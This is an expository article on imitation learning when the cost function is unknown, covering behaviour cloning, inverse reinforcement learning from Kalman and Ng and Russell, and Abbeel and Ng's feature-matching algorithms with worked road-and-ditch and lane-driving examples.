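# Imitation learning when the cost function is unknown

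## Imitating an expert whose costs are unknown

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from recordings of an expert, who may be a person or a computer program. Each recording, or demonstration, shows which action the expert took in each situation, but not what the expert was trying to achieve or how much worse another action would have been. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent receives a numerical reward or cost after each action and improves by trial and error.

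Highway driving is a standard example. Most drivers can demonstrate an hour of it without preparation. Writing a cost function for it is much harder, because nobody knows how much weight to give speed against following distance, or a smooth ride against an early arrival. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose driving as their example for this reason. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, note that people who can perform a task often cannot program a robot to do it. A poor cost function can also do harm. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, warn that optimisation may exploit a cost function in ways its designer never wanted, and that trial and error with a real machine can be expensive or unsafe.

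### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) define in *Reinforcement Learning*. It has a set of states $S$ (for a driver, the positions and speeds of their own car and those nearby) and a set of actions $A$. A transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A cost function $c(s,a)$ assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and each trajectory starts in a state drawn from a distribution $\mu$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, regardless of how the agent got there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

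In a finite-horizon problem every trajectory lasts $H$ steps, and the quantity to keep low is the expected total cost

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

In a discounted problem, the trajectory never ends. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the cost once for every step that has passed, which keeps the sum finite. If no single cost exceeds 1, the total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps. Agarwal and colleagues also interpret $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the trajectory ends after each step, in which case the average total of the undiscounted costs is the same.

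The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected future cost when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected future cost when the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. With a finite horizon, both also depend on how many steps remain. Many authors, including Agarwal and colleagues, use rewards instead of costs. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so minimising expected cost is the same as maximising expected reward, and each "min" in a cost formula becomes a "max" in the reward version.

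### Road and ditch

An example with two states, road and ditch, can show much of what makes imitation difficult. Every trajectory starts on the road. There, the action "steer" keeps the agent on the road and "drift" takes it into the ditch. Neither action leads out of the ditch. The hidden cost is 1 for each step in the ditch and 0 for each step on the road.

The expert always steers and incurs no cost, so every demonstration is the same alternating sequence of road and steer. A policy that first drifts at step $t$ spends the remaining $H-t$ steps in the ditch and incurs a cost of $H-t$, so earlier mistakes cost more. With $H=10$, drifting at the first step costs 9, while drifting at the last step costs nothing because the trajectory ends before the policy spends a step in the ditch.

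### Counting visits

One way to compute a policy's expected cost is to follow the agent through time and add up the costs as they arrive. Another is to count how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, then multiply each count by its price. The table of expected counts is the policy's occupancy measure,

$$d_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Pr{}_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a),$$

and swapping the order of two sums gives

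$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\Pr{}_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)\,c(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

A policy's expected cost is its occupancy measure times the cost, summed over all state-action pairs. In the ten-step example, the expert's occupancy measure is 10 at (road, steer) and zero elsewhere. A policy that drifts immediately has a 1 at (road, drift) and a total of 9 in the ditch, where the cost is 1, so its expected cost is 9.

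The discounted version gives later visits less weight. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) uses these discounted counts directly, whereas Agarwal and colleagues multiply them by $1-\gamma$ so that they add up to 1, which changes only the scale.

What makes this useful for imitation is that the policy enters the formula only through $d_\pi$, and the learner can estimate the expert's $d$ from demonstrations by counting, without ever seeing a cost. If the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's, the two expected costs agree for every possible $c$. If it is merely close, and no cost is larger than $c_{\max}$ in size, then

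$$\big|J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)\big|\;\le\;c_{\max}\sum_{s,a}\big|d_\pi(s,a)-d_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big|,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. Matching the counts is sufficient but it isn't necessary. The policy that steers nine times and drifts on the last step has a different occupancy measure from the expert's and pays the same zero.

### The goal

The learner starts with a set of $N$ demonstrations. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a typical way to collect them, in which a person controls the agent by keyboard or joystick while a program logs the states and actions, but not the person's policy. Some algorithms then flatten the trajectories into a collection of state-action pairs, which is enough to count visits but discards which state followed which action.

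From this material the learner has to produce a policy $\hat\pi$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_c(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J_c(\pi_E)+\varepsilon,$$

where $c$ is the true cost. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, state the goal in this form, with rewards in place of costs. The $\varepsilon$ is the performance gap that the user will tolerate, and $\delta$ allows for an unlucky, unrepresentative batch of recordings. Ho and colleagues ask for the same inequality with no $\varepsilon$ at all.

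The standard is relative to the expert, so a learner can meet it by copying a mediocre driver perfectly or by driving better than that driver. Agarwal and colleagues assume an optimal expert to simplify their analysis, but the inequality makes sense without that assumption. The inequality does require the expert and learner to have the same states and actions available. Gammelli and colleagues point out that this can fail when a human demonstrates for a robot that cannot physically make the same movements.

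The learner cannot evaluate either side of the inequality because both contain the unknown $c$. Behaviour cloning avoids the cost by using supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the cost. Both Osa and colleagues and Gammelli and colleagues divide the field into these two approaches.

### Three kinds of access

The problem's difficulty depends heavily on what the learner can use besides recordings. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) defines three settings. In the no-interaction setting, the learner has only $N$ expert trajectories and cannot try actions to see where they lead. On the road-and-ditch task, these are $N$ copies of one recording that never shows the ditch, so the learner has no evidence about what happens if it drifts.

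In the known-transition setting, the learner has the same recordings plus the exact transition function and the starting distribution, but the cost stays hidden. The learner can now work out that drifting ends in the ditch for good, but it can infer whether the ditch is bad only from the expert never going there. Exact probabilities are hard to obtain, so in practice a simulator often replaces them. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish a generative model, which returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner chooses, from episodic access, in which the learner must begin at the start and act to reach any state it wants to know about. IRL belongs in this setting because, as Viano and colleagues define it, the learner knows the dynamics or can act in the environment but cannot question the expert.

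In the active setting, the learner starts with no recordings but acts for $N$ episodes and may ask the expert what to do during them. It can do at least as well as a learner given $N$ recordings, since it can produce $N$ demonstrations itself by following the expert's advice at every step.

Settings described as "interactive" differ widely in what the expert's answer contains. In Rajaraman et al. and Viano et al., the expert names an action and the costs remain hidden. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on learning with few assumptions about the policy class, the expert returns its value function at the queried state and action. Agarwal et al. also let the learner see the rewards. If a learner driving a car asks for help when it is already in a ditch, an expert who can only name an action will answer "steer", which does nothing there, while an expert who reports values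 would reveal the cost of being in the ditch.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* notes that extra access has drawbacks, since estimating values with a simulator may take a great deal of computation, and the expert may be a human who has to supply the labels. For highway driving, that person would have to answer many awkward questions, such as what they would do in a car that is already halfway off the road.

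### Testing a guessed cost

A learner can easily estimate the expert's total cost under a guessed cost function by averaging over the demonstrations, but that total alone is little help in judging whether the guess explains them. In the ten-step road and ditch example, a "flat" guess assigns a cost of 1 to every step, while a "toll" guess assigns 1 to each step on the road and 0 to each step in the ditch. The expert's total is 10 under both. Under the flat guess, every other policy also totals 10, so steering is as good as anything else. Under the toll guess, a policy that drifts into the ditch at once totals only 1, which would make the expert's behaviour absurd. To tell the guesses apart, the learner has to find the lowest cost that any policy could achieve under each, which is a planning problem.

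Ho and colleagues attribute the heavy computation in IRL to this step. The method assumes that the expert is optimal for the true cost, so it must compare the expert with all other policies under each candidate cost. Most IRL algorithms do this by running reinforcement learning on the candidate. Checking policies one at a time is impractical, since even 20 states and 4 actions allow $4^{20}$ deterministic policies, about a trillion. The candidate cost also changes from round to round, so reinforcement learning must be run repeatedly. Ho and colleagues warn that if it stops short of the optimum, the quality of the imitation can drop significantly.

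Value iteration is perhaps the simplest planner. It keeps a table $Q(s,a)$, initially all zeros, and repeatedly updates every entry:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Each sweep multiplies the largest possible error in the table by $\gamma$. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the policy that picks the lowest-cost action in each state comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after $\log\!\big(2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)\big)/(1-\gamma)$ sweeps. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, this is about 990 sweeps, for total costs that can reach 100. The work per sweep grows with $|S|^2|A|$. With a finite horizon, a single pass from the last step back to the first gives the exact answer. Under the toll guess, the last step costs 1 on the road and 0 in the ditch. One step earlier, steering costs $1+1=2$ and drifting costs $1+0=1$, so drifting has the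 lower cost, as it does at every earlier step.

The linear programming approach makes the occupancy measure itself the unknown. Expected cost is linear in $d$, so planning becomes the minimisation of $\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,c(s,a)$ over all the occupancy measures that some policy can produce. In the discounted case these are exactly the non-negative tables that satisfy, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a d(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

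This is a conservation law, in which visits to a state equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. For the expert on the road with $\gamma=0.9$, it gives $10=1+0.9\times 10$. Once a solver has found the best $d$, the policy is $\pi(a\mid s)=d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$ for any state that has visits under $d$. Agarwal and colleagues show that this method finds an exact optimum in polynomial time. It needs a variable for every state-action pair, which Ho and colleagues avoid in large environments by optimising a policy directly.

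Policy gradient methods do without the table. The policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, often the weights of a neural network, and the algorithm moves them in small steps against the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J_c(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;Q^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

which makes an action less likely the more cost tends to follow it. Because this is an average over the policy's own trajectories, the learner can estimate it by running the policy, with no formula for $P$. REINFORCE, the basic version, replaces $Q$ with the total cost of the sampled trajectory. Gammelli and colleagues give two refinements: count only the costs that come after the action, since it cannot have caused earlier ones, and subtract an average (a "baseline") to reduce the noise. Noise is the chief weakness of the plain method. Ho and colleagues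 describe its variance as extreme, enough to make training very slow or to make it diverge, and even their more stable variant guarantees only a local minimum. The toll guess shows where some of the trouble comes from. A policy that drifts with probability 1% per step stays on the road for the first nine steps in about 91% of runs. All those runs cost 10, and none of them contains any sign that a policy costing 1 exists.

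The choice of planner depends on what the learner has access to. Value iteration and the linear program need the transition function, while policy gradient needs an environment or a simulator to act in. A learner with only demonstrations has neither. It can try to estimate $P$ from the recorded transitions, but if the expert never drifts, the recordings don't show what happens after drifting, and any plan based on them depends on a guess about the most important transition.

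## Copying actions and inferring rewards, 1964 to 2000

Control engineers were asking what an observed controller might be optimising decades before machine learning researchers did. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman studied the question for linear systems, whose state $x$ changes at the rate $Ax+Bu$ when the controller applies $u$. Given a linear control law $u=-Kx$, he wanted to find every quadratic cost for which it is optimal. Quadratic costs penalise the squared distance from a target state and the squared control effort. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) credits Kalman with inventing inverse optimal control by asking whether every law that stabilises a linear system is optimal for some meaningful quadratic cost. Kalman proved that some stabilising laws are not optimal for any such cost, and characterised the laws that are.

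A system with one variable shows why. Let $x$ change at the rate $x+u$, so that without control it moves away from zero. The law $u=-kx$ brings it back whenever $k>1$. If the cost is the integral of $qx^2+u^2$, this law is optimal only when $q=k(k-2)$. A gain of $k=3$ is therefore optimal for $q=3$. A gain of $k=1.5$ also stabilises the system, but it would need $q=-0.75$, which would reward deviation from zero. Kalman's general condition concerns the system's response to oscillations of every frequency, and for this system it requires $k$ to be at least 2. Researchers soon applied the idea to people, assuming that a human operating a manual control was optimising some cost and trying to compute that cost.

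### ALVINN

Kalman began with a formula for the controller, which nobody has for a human driver. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a neural network to copy the steering without inferring a cost function, an early case of behaviour cloning. The system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), drove a converted Chevy van. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes a version that took its input from a camera and a laser range finder and learned from simulated roads.

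In a 1991 follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reported that a workstation needed about six hours to draw 1,200 simulated roads, and that a network trained on roads that were too straight performed poorly at a sharp bend. He therefore had the network learn from a person driving the van. Its input was now a video image shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels. These 960 values fed 5 hidden units, which fed 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, with just under 5,000 connections in total. The training target was a smooth hump of activation centred on the driver's steering direction, so slightly different views of the road required only slightly different outputs. To steer, the program found the most active output unit and used the centre of mass of the hump around it as the steering direction.

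Pomerleau saw two problems with learning from a good driver. A person who stays in the middle of the road never shows how to get back to it, and a long straight stretch can make the network forget how to take bends. To supply the missing recoveries, software shifted each camera image sideways to imitate views from seven positions on each side of the driver's line, spaced 0.25 metres apart and reaching 1.75 metres out. It moved nearby pixels more than distant ones to keep the perspective right, and corrected the steering direction for each displacement.

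The original image and its 14 shifted copies then replaced 15 of the 200 images in a training buffer. The program removed the ten that the network already predicted best, which kept images of straight road from filling the buffer. It picked the other five at random, because otherwise the driver's momentary mistakes, which the network could never learn to predict, would have accumulated.

After each replacement, the network trained once on the whole buffer. About 50 rounds were enough, which took roughly five minutes with a person driving at 4 miles per hour. The trained network processed 25 images per second and drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined two-lane highway, and each drove for up to half a mile. Pomerleau doesn't compare the network's steering errors with the driver's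 in the paper, so the performance gap is unknown.

The shifted images worked because Pomerleau knew how a road looks from off to one side and which way to turn to get back, which the demonstrations did not show. The shifted images covered only sideways displacement on a visible road. A general analysis of what happens when a copied policy drifts off the expert's path did not appear until 2010.

### Russell's question

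A network like ALVINN can imitate a driver without any record of what the driver cares about. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed learning what an agent cares about and named the problem inverse reinforcement learning. Choi and Kim (2011) reproduce his statement of the problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*. The learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the agent's environment and body, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

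Part of the motivation for inferring rewards was scientific. A foraging bee weighs nectar against flight time and the risk from wind and predators. A biologist who sets those weights in advance assumes the answer to an empirical question. Economists were already estimating the aims behind observed decisions, and *Learning agents for uncertain environments* cites Thomas Sargent's 1978 work on firms' demand for labour. The other motivation came from engineering, because a designer may have only a rough idea of the right reward for a task such as highway driving.

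### The inequality

Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the question into mathematics. They began with an easy case, in which the learner knows the transition function and the expert's entire policy, and the expert is optimal. The reward depends only on the state, so with $N$ states the unknown is a list $R$ of $N$ numbers. Relabelling the actions in each state lets the expert's choice always be $a_1$. Let $P_{a_1}$ be the $N\times N$ table whose row for state $s$ gives the probabilities of the next state after $a_1$, and let $P_a$ be the same table for another action $a$. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if

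$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\succeq\;0\qquad\text{for every } a\neq a_1,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and "$\succeq 0$" means that no entry is negative.

The expert's value function satisfies $V=R+\gamma P_{a_1}V$, since a state's value is its own reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Solving for $V$ gives $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. The inverse matrix equals $I+\gamma P_{a_1}+\gamma^2P_{a_1}^2+\dots$, so each row lists the expert's expected discounted visits to every state from one starting state. Multiplying $V$ by $P_{a_1}$ gives the expected value of the next state after the expert's action, and multiplying it by $P_a$ gives the same for the alternative. The inequality therefore requires that the expert can never gain by deviating for one step and then returning to the usual policy.

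Checking single steps is enough, because a policy in a Markov decision process is optimal if no one-step deviation improves it. For 20 states and 4 actions, this means checking 60 linear inequalities instead of comparing the policy with a trillion others. Choi and Kim give a version for rewards that also depend on the action, with the difference in immediate reward added to the left-hand side of each inequality.

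On the road-and-ditch task with $\gamma=0.9$, steering leaves the state unchanged, so $P_{a_1}=I$ and the inverse matrix is $10I$. The row for the road becomes $10\,(R_{\text{road}}-R_{\text{ditch}})\ge 0$. The row for the ditch becomes $0\ge 0$ because both actions have the same effect there. The true reward, 0 on the road and −1 in the ditch, satisfies both conditions. The toll guess, −1 on the road and 0 in the ditch, violates the road condition.

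A reward of zero everywhere also passes, on this task and on any other. With $R=0$, the left-hand side is a matrix multiplied by a list of zeros, which is zero whatever the transitions or the expert's actions. All policies then earn the same reward, so the expert's is among the best. The flat guess also makes the left-hand side zero, because each row of $P_{a_1}$ and of $P_a$ adds up to 1 and a constant reward cancels when one matrix is subtracted from the other.

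Kalman had found controllers that were not optimal for any meaningful quadratic cost. If rewards are unrestricted, however, every policy is optimal for infinitely many reward functions. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as the key issue in all their algorithms. Assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally is not enough to identify its reward, and researchers did not begin to work out in detail which rewards the demonstrations leave possible until 2016.

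### Picking one reward

Ng and Russell's answer was to add preferences of their own. They looked for the reward under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by the widest margin, and among such rewards they favoured small ones. As Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, the program is to maximise

$$\sum_{s}\min_{a\neq a_1}\big(P_{a_1}(s)-P_a(s)\big)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;-\;\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|$$

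subject to the inequality above and to $|R(s)|\le R_{\max}$, where $P_a(s)$ is the row of $P_a$ for state $s$. Without the limit $R_{\max}$, doubling a reward would double its margin and the program would have no maximum. The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, pushes the rewards of most states to exactly zero. If $\lambda$ is too large, it pushes all of them there and the degenerate solution returns. Fischer describes a threshold $\lambda_0$ at which this happens, and suggests a value just below it as the way to get the simplest reward that isn't zero everywhere.

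Adding a variable for each state removes the nonlinear minimum and absolute values, leaving a linear program that standard solvers handle efficiently. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) return to this formulation because most existing methods solve nonconvex problems, which is a drawback where robustness and reproducibility matter. They also extend it to recorded trajectories that are inconsistent with optimal behaviour.

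With $R_{\max}=1$, the road-and-ditch program maximises $10\,(R_{\text{road}}-R_{\text{ditch}})-\lambda\,(|R_{\text{road}}|+|R_{\text{ditch}}|)$. For any $\lambda$ below 10 it returns $+1$ on the road and $-1$ in the ditch, and for any $\lambda$ above 10 it returns zero for both. Neither matches the true rewards, which are 0 on the road and $-1$ in the ditch. With $\lambda$ below 10, the program does find a reward that makes steering the only sensible action, but the values depend as much on the margin rule as on the expert's behaviour.

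Another weakness of the margin rule is that a state has no effect on the choice of reward if another action there leads to the same next states as the expert's action, with the same probabilities. The gap between the expert's action and the next-best one is then zero under every admissible reward, even if a third action would be disastrous. Choi and Kim note that the rule may fail when several policies are optimal, and they had more success when they added up the margins over all alternative actions.

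For problems with too many states to list, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features, $R(s)=\alpha_1\phi_1(s)+\dots+\alpha_d\phi_d(s)$, with each weight between −1 and 1. They checked the inequality only at a sample of states. Because the features might not be able to express any nonzero reward that makes the expert optimal, they also allowed violations of the inequality but penalized them by multiplying negative margins by 2, a factor they chose heuristically.

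### Learning from trajectories

A learner seldom has the expert's complete policy. Ng and Russell's third algorithm needs only demonstrations, along with a way to simulate any policy and a planning subroutine that finds the best policy for any guessed reward. It averages each feature's discounted total over the demonstrations, which gives the expert's value under any choice of weights. It then generates one random policy, estimates that policy's feature totals by simulation, and repeats three steps:

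1. Solve a linear program for the weights that make the expert's value exceed the values of all the policies found so far by as much as possible, again counting shortfalls twice.
2. Run the planning subroutine to find an optimal policy for the new reward.
3. Simulate that policy and add it to the list.

The loop ends when the user is satisfied with the reward. On the road-and-ditch task, one round is enough. A policy that chooses randomly between steering and drifting spends about 1.8 discounted steps on the road, compared with the expert's 10. The linear program therefore sets the weights to $+1$ for road and $-1$ for ditch, and the planner returns the expert's policy. Larger problems take more rounds, and each requires a full planning run. A course at Brown University (2024) presents the algorithm as an important first step that was not very practical or efficient.

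### The experiments

Ng and Russell tested the three algorithms on small problems whose true rewards they knew. The first was a 5-by-5 grid in which the agent starts at the bottom left and earns a reward of 1 at the top right. It can move in four directions, but it moves at random 30% of the time. The learner had the full policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces the plots, in which the recovered reward becomes simpler as $\lambda$ rises. Shaz-5's later re-implementation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* closely approximated the true reward.

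The second problem was the mountain car, a standard test in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill. The true reward is −1 per step until it arrives, and the learner could build a reward from 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position. Shaz-5's version again captured the structure of the true reward. In a variant, Ng and Russell moved the goal to the bottom of the valley, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere.

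Only the third experiment used sampled trajectories. The agent moved around a continuous unit square in noisy steps of length 0.2, with a reward of 1 inside one corner region and 0 outside it. The learner had 225 bell-shaped features. *1. Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning 2. Apprenticeship Learning*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, lists 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps for each policy evaluated, or 150,000 steps per evaluation. The best policy for the recovered reward had an error of 3% to 10% compared with the truly optimal policy, but the two did not differ significantly in quality when measured by the true reward.

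That result is encouraging about behaviour but is weaker evidence about the reward, since many rewards lead to nearly the same policy. The conditions were also favourable, because the expert was optimal and the learner could run unlimited simulations.

### Whether rewards transfer

Ng and Russell's larger reason for wanting the reward was that they considered it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", in a passage quoted by The Gradient. The grid illustrates succinctness, since a policy must specify an action for each of 24 squares while the true reward is a single number in one corner. On transfer, Arora and Doshi (2018) argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a small change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward unchanged.

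Suppose the van's controls are swapped, so that "steer" now leads into the ditch and "drift" stays on the road. A cloned policy keeps choosing "steer" and ends up in the ditch. A learner with the reward $+1$ for road and $-1$ for ditch can plan again and choose "drift", provided its model of the controls has been updated.

But the argument is about the expert's true reward, and the learner has only one of the many rewards that fit the expert's behavior. Ng and Russell tested each recovered reward in the environment that had produced it, so their experiments did not test the claim. A McGill University course (2024) lists the claim as a "presupposition" of the method, which seems right given the evidence available in 2000.

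The claim can fail if trips can end, rather than going on forever as they have so far. Suppose the driver can either stop at once or go on for two more steps of road and one of ditch, then stop. Under the true reward, stopping at once scores 0 and going on scores less, because of the step in the ditch. Under the recovered reward, the two steps of road outweigh the one in the ditch, so the learner drives into the ditch.

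## Matching the expert's average behaviour, 2004 to 2008

Ng and Russell's method picks one of many rewards that fit the demonstrations, and a learner that plans with the wrong one may perform badly. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can do nearly as well as the expert without identifying the right reward, provided that the designer can list everything the reward might depend on.

For a driver, the features might include whether the car has just hit another and which lane it is in. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1 that the learner can read from the state. The designer chooses the $k$ features, collected in a vector $\phi(s)$, but does not have to specify their weights. The true reward is $w^*\cdot\phi(s)$, where the weights $w^*$ are unknown and their absolute values add up to at most 1.

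### Feature expectations

The feature expectations of a policy are the average discounted totals of its features,

$$\Phi(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big].$$

They condense the occupancy measure into $k$ numbers. Because the reward is linear in the features, a policy's expected total reward is $w^*\cdot\Phi(\pi)$. Writing $\Phi_E$ for the expert's feature expectations, suppose the learner finds a policy with $\|\Phi(\pi)-\Phi_E\|_2\le\varepsilon$. Then

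$$\big|w^*\cdot\Phi(\pi)-w^*\cdot\Phi_E\big|\;\le\;\|w^*\|_2\,\|\Phi(\pi)-\Phi_E\|_2\;\le\;\varepsilon.$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the length of $w^*$ cannot exceed the sum of its entries' absolute values. The learner never needs to know $w^*$. Ho and colleagues point out that the distance $\|\Phi(\pi)-\Phi_E\|_2$ equals the largest performance gap that any weights of length 1 or less could produce, so reducing it reduces the learner's worst-case gap. If the features cannot exactly express the true reward, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error at any state.

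A small driving task shows what matching does and doesn't achieve. The first feature is 1 in the right lane, the second is 1 in the middle lane, and both are 0 off the road. Multiplying the feature expectations by $1-\gamma$ turns them into shares of discounted time. Each of the three available policies stays in one place for the whole trip, which gives $(1,0)$ in the right lane, $(0,1)$ in the middle lane and $(0,0)$ off the road. The expert has $(0.6,0.3)$, and so spends a tenth of the discounted time off the road.

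A learner can match this by choosing at random, before each trip, to drive the whole way in the right lane (with probability 0.6), in the middle lane (0.3) or off the road (0.1). Its expected reward then equals the expert's for every possible $w^*$, although none of its trips resembles any of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng allow such mixtures of policies, with one policy drawn at random for each trajectory.

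Among rewards built from the two features, this expert is optimal only for the one with both weights at zero. Under any other weights, at least one of the three policies scores higher than the expert. A method that looks for a reward making the expert optimal would therefore learn nothing here, but feature matching still works. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert tries to maximise the reward, but not that the expert succeeds.

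### The max-margin method

Abbeel and Ng gave two algorithms for finding a policy with the right feature expectations. The first resembles Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories:

1. Estimate $\Phi_E$ by averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations. Pick any policy $\pi_0$ and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin $t$. That is, maximise $\min_j w\cdot(\Phi_E-\Phi(\pi_j))$.
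3. If $t\le\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Run the planning subroutine to find an optimal policy for the reward $w\cdot\phi$.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, or estimate them by simulation, add the policy to the list and go back to step 2.

Only step 4 calls the planner, but it does so in every round. The limit on the length of $w$ makes step 2 a quadratic program, whereas Ng and Russell could use a linear one. Step 2 is the same calculation that a support vector machine uses to separate two groups of points by the widest gap, with the expert as one group and the policies found so far as the other.

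When the loop stops, no weights can make the expert better than every policy on the list by more than $\varepsilon$. At least one policy is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the expert under the true weights, but the learner can't tell which. Abbeel and Ng suggest letting the designer try out the policies and choose, and show that the designer never needs to consider more than $k+1$ of them. Alternatively, a second quadratic program finds the mixture of policies whose feature expectations are closest to $\Phi_E$.

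In the driving task, the learner starts from the off-road policy. The first margin is 0.671, and the planner returns the right-lane policy. The next weights are $(0,1)$, with a margin of 0.3, and the planner returns the middle-lane policy. After these two calls to the planner, the margin is zero, and the second program finds the mixture of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 exactly.

### The projection method

The second algorithm replaces the quadratic program in the loop with a few lines of arithmetic. It keeps a single running average $\bar\Phi$, initially the feature expectations of $\pi_0$. In each round it sets $w=\Phi_E-\bar\Phi$, which points from the average towards the expert, and calls the planner for the best policy under $w$. If that policy has feature expectations $\Phi_{\text{new}}$, the average moves to the point nearest the expert on the line between the two:

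$$\bar\Phi\leftarrow\bar\Phi+\alpha(\Phi_{\text{new}}-\bar\Phi),\qquad \alpha=\frac{(\Phi_{\text{new}}-\bar\Phi)\cdot(\Phi_E-\bar\Phi)}{\|\Phi_{\text{new}}-\bar\Phi\|_2^2}.$$

On the driving task it proceeds like this:

| Round | Weights given to the planner | Planner's policy | New average | Distance to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0, 0) | 0.671 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.3) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.300 |
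| 2 | (0, 0.3) | (0, 1) | (0.468, 0.221) | 0.154 |
| 3 | (0.132, 0.079) | (1, 0) | (0.553, 0.185) | 0.124 |

In round 2, for instance, the average is at $(0.6,0)$ and falls short of the expert's only in middle-lane time, so the weights reward only that. The planner returns $(0,1)$, and $\alpha=0.3/1.36\approx 0.22$ moves the average 22% of the way to that point. The weights change direction from round to round because they track the remaining gap between the mixture and the expert, rather than successively estimating the expert's reward.

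Progress slows after the second round, and a fourth round brings the distance down only to 0.104, because the off-road policy still makes up 24% of the mixture when the right share is 10%. The method can reduce that share only by adding more of other policies.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, found both the explanation and a remedy in older work. The projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which dates from 1956 and minimises a convex function over a set by repeatedly solving a linear problem on that set. Here the linear problem is planning. A known variant adds "away steps", which directly reduce the weight on a bad earlier choice. In the driving task, an away step in round 3 cuts the off-road share and brings the distance to 0.015, compared with 0.124 without it. Zahavy and colleagues prove that with away steps the error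 shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and their experiments on a small grid and a driving simulator showed clearly faster convergence. The exponential rate depends on a geometric constant of the set of achievable feature expectations, but they leave open how to bound that constant from the properties of the decision process.

### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem says that both of their algorithms reach $t\le\varepsilon$ within

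$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The proof follows one round of the projection method. The expert is itself a possible answer to the planning problem, so the planner's policy must score at least as well as the expert under $w$. Geometrically, the new policy's point lies level with the expert or beyond it, as seen from the current average. It can lie off to one side, but not by more than $\sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$, the greatest distance between any two feature expectations. The line from the average to the new point must therefore pass reasonably close to the expert, and a round that begins at distance $t$ multiplies the distance by at most

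$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{k+(1-\gamma)^2t^2}}.$$

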